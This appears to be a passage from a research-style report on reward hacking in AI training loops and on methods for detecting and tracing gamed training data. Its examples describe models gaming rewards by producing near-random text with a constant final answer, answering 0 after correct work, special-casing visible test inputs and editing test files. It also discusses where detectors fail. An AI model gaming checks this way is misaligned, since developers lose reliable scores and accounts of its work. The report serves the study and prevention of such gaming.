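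Using separate models to write and answer the questions helped. When a single model did both, the share of correct labels fell from 63.4 per cent in the first round to 33.8 per cent in the fourth, and the model's test score fell in every round after the first. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

The danger is clearest when training rewards agreement for a long time. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the majority vote, so training makes it more common, and it then wins even more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the model towards certainty in its most likely answer, right or wrong.

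In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. On the largest set of problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. It had learned to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

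*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model answering science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's other attempts also gave 0.

A developer who tracked only agreement, the proxy score here, would have seen the model reach a perfect score. Shafayat and colleagues recommend monitoring accuracy on a small set of problems with true answers and stopping training when that accuracy peaks.

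The labels a model makes for itself don't always get worse. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) combines such labels with a small amount of labelled data, and the accuracy of the model's labels rose over three rounds even as the selected problems became harder. The outcome therefore depends on how the model chooses its labels and on whether anything outside the loop keeps them accurate.

### Why model collapse is a different problem

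Models trained repeatedly on model-written text can also deteriorate without gaming. Vo and colleagues trace this concern, known as *model collapse*, to a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. One cause is chance. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The next model then has no example to learn from, and over many rounds the rare answers disappear.

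A shortcut that appears once in 1,000 attempts would probably disappear over several generations if each model simply copied a small sample of its predecessor's output, because small samples tend to miss rare behaviour. But if the output is first filtered by a test that the shortcut passes and honest attempts usually fail, the shortcut would become more common.

Model collapse and gaming also affect test scores differently. The repetitive output that comes with collapse tends to lower them, whereas successful gaming raises the score that the developer is watching. Keeping human-written text in the training data is a standard remedy for collapse because it restores the rare cases. It also dilutes gamed examples, but it doesn't close the loophole, so later reinforcement learning can still reward gaming.

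Both problems can occur in one training run. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran R-Zero and used pairs of neighbouring words to measure the variety of the Challenger's questions. The measure fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps and then recovered. But the questions became much longer during the recovery, and longer questions naturally contain more different word pairs. The added length was also the main reason the questions became harder to answer. Anyone who tracked only variety and difficulty would have thought the Challenger was improving.

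Yu and colleagues then added human-written examples, either 1 or 5 per cent of a collection of 232,000. The Challenger sometimes saw a few of them before writing, and the Solver trained on them alongside the synthetic questions. Length and variety stayed stable. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average test score was 53.7 under R-Zero, 55.1 with 1 per cent of the human data and 56.7 with 5 per cent. The researchers also changed how they selected questions by difficulty and gave the Challenger preliminary training, so the human data may not account for the whole gain.

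### Repeated training with fresh judgments

A company can also update the scoring system in every round. Chatbot developers often use a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers during training. A chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have people compare the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model on those choices.

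In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested whether this solves the problem or just moves it to a new loophole. They ran four rounds, using a chatbot with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. They used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth.

The gap between the proxy score and the true score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed as the chatbot moved further from its starting point. By the fourth round, the best version's true score no longer collapsed, although its proxy score was still somewhat inflated. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

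The reward model's training data and the chatbot's starting point mattered most. Training the reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, presumably because old loopholes stayed closed and the reward model had more data. Restarting the chatbot from the same initial model each round worked better than continuing with the previous round's chatbot. When the researchers continued with a chatbot that had learned to exploit the reward model, better reward models did not repair it, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new chatbots helped on average but could not fix the worst runs.

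This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that traits grow most reliably when training continues from one round to the next. But restarting also discards whatever useful behaviour the previous model had learned, and it removes only what is stored in the model itself. If the developer then fine-tunes the restarted model on the old one's outputs, the habit can return through the data, as it may have done with OpenAI's goblins.

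The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and real human judges are less consistent than a simulated one. The narrowing gap also depended on new judgments from outside the loop in every round. If the previous chatbot had supplied them, the reward model could have learned to give high scores to the shortcuts it was supposed to penalize.

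## Tracing a shortcut back to its source in the training data

When a successor games its tests, it may have learned to do so from its predecessor's data or during reinforcement learning. Both happened in the puzzle experiment, depending on the model. Developers need to know the cause because a model trained on clean data can still find an open loophole, and a model that learned gaming from the data may still game other tests after one loophole is closed.

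### How many examples to read

The simplest method is to read a random sample of the predecessor's output. If *c* is the contamination ratio and the reader recognises a share *d* of the cheats, then for a sample of *n* examples

chance of missing every cheat = (1 − c × d)ⁿ

At a contamination ratio of 1.2 per cent, as in o4-mini's solutions, a reader who checks 100 examples and recognizes every cheat in them still has about a 30 per cent chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 250 examples, or about 500 if the reader recognizes only half the cheats. Finding no cheats in 250 examples suggests only that the ratio is below about 1.2 per cent. Detecting a ratio of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 examples.

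Developers can avoid much of this work by looking first at the tasks that the predecessor found hard, because outcome filtering concentrates cheats there. In the earlier example, half of the passing runs on hard tasks were cheats, so a random sample of ten of those runs would include at least one cheat 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers can find such tasks by their low pass rates.

A sample can reveal contamination, but removing it means checking every example.

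### Checking the true score

Developers can also grade some of the examples using a check that the predecessor never saw, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their arithmetic puzzles. For programs, the check is usually a set of extra tests. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspect, though it may just have an ordinary bug.

To avoid this confusion, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a strict rule in one of its settings: a program counted as gamed only if it passed every example in the instructions and failed every other test. This avoids flagging genuine but partly correct programs, but it misses a program that stores the examples' expected answers and passes one other test by chance.

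Hidden tests also miss shortcuts in programs that work. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and ran 12 hidden tests for each problem. In 150 attempts, the program contained a shortcut but passed the hidden tests. In nearly all of these, the model had written a working solution and added special cases for the visible inputs. A correct fix copied from the internet would also pass hidden tests.

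Failed cheats are easy to overlook too. At first, Jiang and colleagues examined only attempts that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file. A later audit added 8,413 shortcuts, mostly failed attempts, which made up about a quarter of the final total. Filtering by outcome would discard such attempts, but a developer who trains on unfiltered runs would keep them.

### How well automatic detectors work

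A language model can read far more examples than people can. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. It measured each model's *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random gamed example a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Qwen 3.5 Flash did best, at 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.960 and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of clean examples, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3 per cent. Testing one detector cost less than five dollars.

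About half of those examples were gamed. Real training data may contain far fewer cheats, in which case a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Gemini's accuracy implies it caught about 89 per cent of the gamed examples. If it did equally well on o4-mini's puzzle solutions, it would flag about 167 of the 187 cheats along with 339 honest solutions, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

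The flags are still worth using to clean training data. Deleting everything flagged would remove about 2 per cent of the honest solutions and lower the contamination ratio from 1.2 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. But using the flags to estimate how often o4-mini had cheated would give nearly three times the true figure.

Detectors do worse on long records of agents at work. On two datasets of such records, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other data. The share of gamed examples they caught was also 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in several ways, so length may not be the only cause.

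*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a detector must identify the exact commands that make up a hack. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 records of AI research agents. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the hack. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models, found 72.6 per cent of the hacking commands on average, and 69.7 per cent of the commands it flagged were part of the hack. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost as many, 68.6 per cent, but only 54.8 per cent of its flags were correct. Every record contained a hack, so the results don't show how often these models would flag commands in a record without one.

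Comparing records with one another helps to detect hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave detectors coding records either singly or in groups that mixed gamed and clean ones. GPT-5.2's score, which accounts for false alarms as well as missed hacks, rose from 45 per cent on single records to 63 per cent in groups. Detectors often excused a hack because the user in the record had accepted the result.

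A detector's accuracy also depends on the evidence it gets and on the task. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a model saw the task, the agent's record and the outcome, but not the logs showing how the reward was produced. It missed 65 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. By contrast, *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had one false positive and missed no known hacks on contest problems with clear instructions. Developers therefore need to measure a detector's error rate on their own records, for example by planting known cheats, rather than rely on a rate from someone else's benchmark.

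Some false alarms may be useful. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a judge also rated agents that had refused an instruction to hack as highly suspicious, because their reasoning discussed the instruction. These agents had not cheated, but such reasoning can still teach a student model to consider workarounds, so a developer may want to remove these examples. When its threshold allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary clean runs, the judge caught 62 to 71 per cent of the hacks. A simple statistical classifier caught 83 per cent on a larger test set.

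Other shortcuts leave no trace in the written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes looking for these by cutting the reasoning short, forcing the model to answer, and checking whether the answer already earns the reward. An answer that earns it after little of the reasoning may come from a shortcut.

A company that still has the predecessor can also examine that model's internal activity. Jiang and colleagues' detectors combined this activity with features of the finished files and reached an average AUROC of 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The researchers had used permissive wording to prompt the model to take shortcuts, because it did so in only 0.9 per cent of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt. The detectors also worked on attempts made without that wording, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. A company that buys only finished text can't use this method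 because it doesn't have the model.

### Estimating which examples caused the behaviour

Detectors look for gaming in the data. *Data attribution* starts from the successor's behaviour and estimates which training examples caused it. The usual methods compare *gradients*, which describe how the model's error on an example changes as its weights change. The simplest version is

score of example z = cosine of the angle between ∇L(z) and ∇L(q)

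Here L is the training loss and *q* is an instance of the behaviour, such as a program that edits its own test. A high score means that a small training step on *z* would make *q* more likely. More exact methods, called influence functions, also account for how the loss curves around the current weights.

These scores don't depend on what an example appears to be about, so they might find traits hidden in strings of numbers. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three models and three favourite animals for each. They ranked the number sequences by score and trained new student models on different portions. Training on the top 30 per cent of the sequences produced the full effect for Qwen2.5-3B and a preference for dogs. The ranking worked much less well for elephants, and with OLMo-3-7B it hardly worked except for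 dogs.

Scoring single tokens was more reliable than scoring whole sequences. The best signal came from the tokens on which teachers with different favourite animals would have disagreed. To find these tokens, a developer has to train extra teachers with other traits, which is hard without knowing what kind of trait to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method succeeded in one case and failed in another.

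Attribution works better when the bad content is visible. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced a harmful trait, and training on only the worst 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more harmful than training on the full mixture. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution scores worked best for the model used to compute them and only partly carried over to other model families. Rating each example for harmfulness also identified influential examples, so attribution may add little when a reader can already see the problem.

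Shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning are also hard to trace. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in Qwen2.5-1.5B by giving some attempts a bonus for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Attribution methods seemed to find the responsible attempts more than four times as often as chance. But ranking attempts by gradient size alone, which ignores the habit, did about equally well.

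This happens because training steps have larger gradients when attempts at the same task earn different rewards, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning something, but not the attempts that taught it the habit. Among the early steps that affected the model at all, every method did about as well as chance. The results of analyzing single attempts changed when Nautiyal generated new attempts from the same model.

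Attribution also needs an example of the behaviour, so someone has to notice the shortcut first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods for preventing hidden transfer have the same limitation.

### Retraining without the suspect data

An attribution score is only a prediction, and retraining can test it. The developer trains one version of the successor without the suspect examples and another without an equal number of random ones, so that both learn from the same amount of data. Then

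effect of the suspect data = gaming with random examples removed − gaming with suspect examples removed

Nautiyal used this method in an earlier, closely matched experiment. Removing the attempts that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of "QZXBT" answers by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts did not change the rate in any run. Each rate comes from only 20 test prompts, but the contrast is clear. The bonus attempts therefore helped cause these answers, even though attribution could not reliably identify them.

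One run of each version is not enough, because results vary by chance. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with the habit in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of answers. With three runs of each version, the clearest possible result is gaming in all three runs that include the suspect data and in none of the others. If gaming appeared in three of the six runs for unrelated reasons, it would fall into that pattern by chance one time in 20. With four runs of each version, the figure drops to one in 70.

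Retraining can show that a model inherited a shortcut only if both versions also go through the same reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning must last long enough, because a version that would have discovered the shortcut by itself may not show it if training stops early.

### When gaming takes over a training run

Deng and colleagues (October 2026) studied how long this takes in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define the *onset* of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are gamed.

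The initial rate of gaming did not determine when the onset occurred. One model gamed more often than another before training but took longer to reach the onset. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. A comparison between a successor and its control version is therefore fair only if both follow the same training recipe.

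To forecast the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack, which tracks a model's behaviour instead of its weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, gamed or neither. At each step it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities, roughly as follows:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The α values strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, and the β values add new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, so gaming on one problem can spread to others.

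The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast eight training recipes for the larger one. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average. Predicting the median of five real runs from five others of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5 per cent, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. Both errors are zero for one recipe, probably because none of its runs reached the onset. For the other seven, the errors average 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

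The researchers then used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They picked four promising hand-designed orders and compared them in real training with a random order and three simple rules, such as putting easy problems first. With the same problems, the chosen orders delayed the onset of gaming by 96.6 per cent on average. Before the onset, the models also produced slightly more solutions that were correct and free of gaming. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to gaming sooner than many of the alternatives.

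A developer who stops training before the onset could therefore train for almost twice as long. But the loophole remains, and the experiments used only two small models. The threshold of half of attempts being gamed is also far too high for a model that will write its successor's training data. Well before the model reaches it, its output can contain much more than the 1.2 per cent of cheats that caused gaming in the puzzle experiment.

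SimHack can also help with tracing, because its β values estimate how strongly gaming on one problem spreads to others. The program for the highest-ranked problem returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Developers could inspect high-ranked problems first.

### A student from a different base model

If a successor still games its tests after the developer deletes every visible cheat from its training data, the data may contain a hidden pattern that transmits gaming only between models with the same base. To check, the developer can train a second model, from a different base, on the same data and with the same reinforcement learning.

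If both students game, they may have learned from content that any model can understand, or each may have discovered the loophole on its own. Content can pass between model families, since every model that Paulo and colleagues trained on the same harmful advice became misaligned. If only the student that shares the predecessor's base model games, a hidden pattern is more likely, but the other student may be resistant to gaming, as Llama3.1-8B was in the puzzle experiment.

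Each base model therefore needs two control versions. One is trained without the predecessor's data, to show whether the model discovers the shortcut by itself. The other is trained on examples of obvious cheating, to show whether the model can learn to cheat at all.

The form of the shortcut can also help show where it came from. Students in the puzzle experiment copied o4-mini's way of cheating, so a successor that uses its predecessor's unusual trick when easier ones are available probably inherited it.

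The methods reveal different kinds of transfer:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample | Visible cheats and reasoning about workarounds | Rare cheats, hidden traits, test answers passed on through a teacher |
| Hidden true-score check | Wrong labels and cheats that fail the real task | Correct solutions copied from elsewhere, suspicious reasoning, hidden traits |
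| Automatic detectors | Visible cheats and some suspicious reasoning | Hidden traits and many cheats in long records |
| Data attribution | In principle, any example that contributed to a known behaviour | Behaviour that nobody has noticed; unreliable for reinforcement learning |
| Retraining at equal size | Any effect of the removed examples | Effects of the examples that remain |
| Student from a different base | Whether transfer depends on a shared base model | Which examples are responsible |

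Searching the training data will not uncover a biased judge, an inflated score to beat, or a faulty answer key, because those errors are in the evaluation. For a faulty answer key, though, a developer can apply the true-score check to the test itself.

### Records of which model wrote what

Tracing is much easier if the developer knows which model wrote each example. Quan and colleagues' benchmark, for example, records this for most of its free-text examples, along with whether someone had prompted that model to game the task and how the dataset's creators checked the label.

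The developers' reports on K2-Horizon and LLM-jp-4 name the main models that wrote each model's fine-tuning data, but the disclosure about Soofi S does not identify the models that reworded the leaked test questions.

A useful record of training data often needs more than the name of the model that wrote it. It includes the instructions that model was given, because deleting them can make even honest solutions teach a student model to hack. It also includes how the developer filtered the output and whether the student learned from finished text or from probabilities. The record covers more than one generation of models, because a judge can favour a student of its own student.

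What an outside evaluator can check depends on what the developer releases:

- *The training data.* Evaluators can read samples, run detectors and search for test questions. People outside the Soofi consortium found the GPQA questions this way.
- *The data, the base model and the training recipe.* Evaluators can also retrain with and without the suspect examples, if they can afford it.
- *Only access to the finished model.* Evaluators can compare its shortcuts with the predecessor's, but they can't rule out that it discovered them independently.

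A model's answers can also suggest which model taught it, as the small classifier in the preference leakage study showed. But that classifier was trained on examples from every candidate teacher's students, and an evaluator has no such examples when the teacher is unknown.
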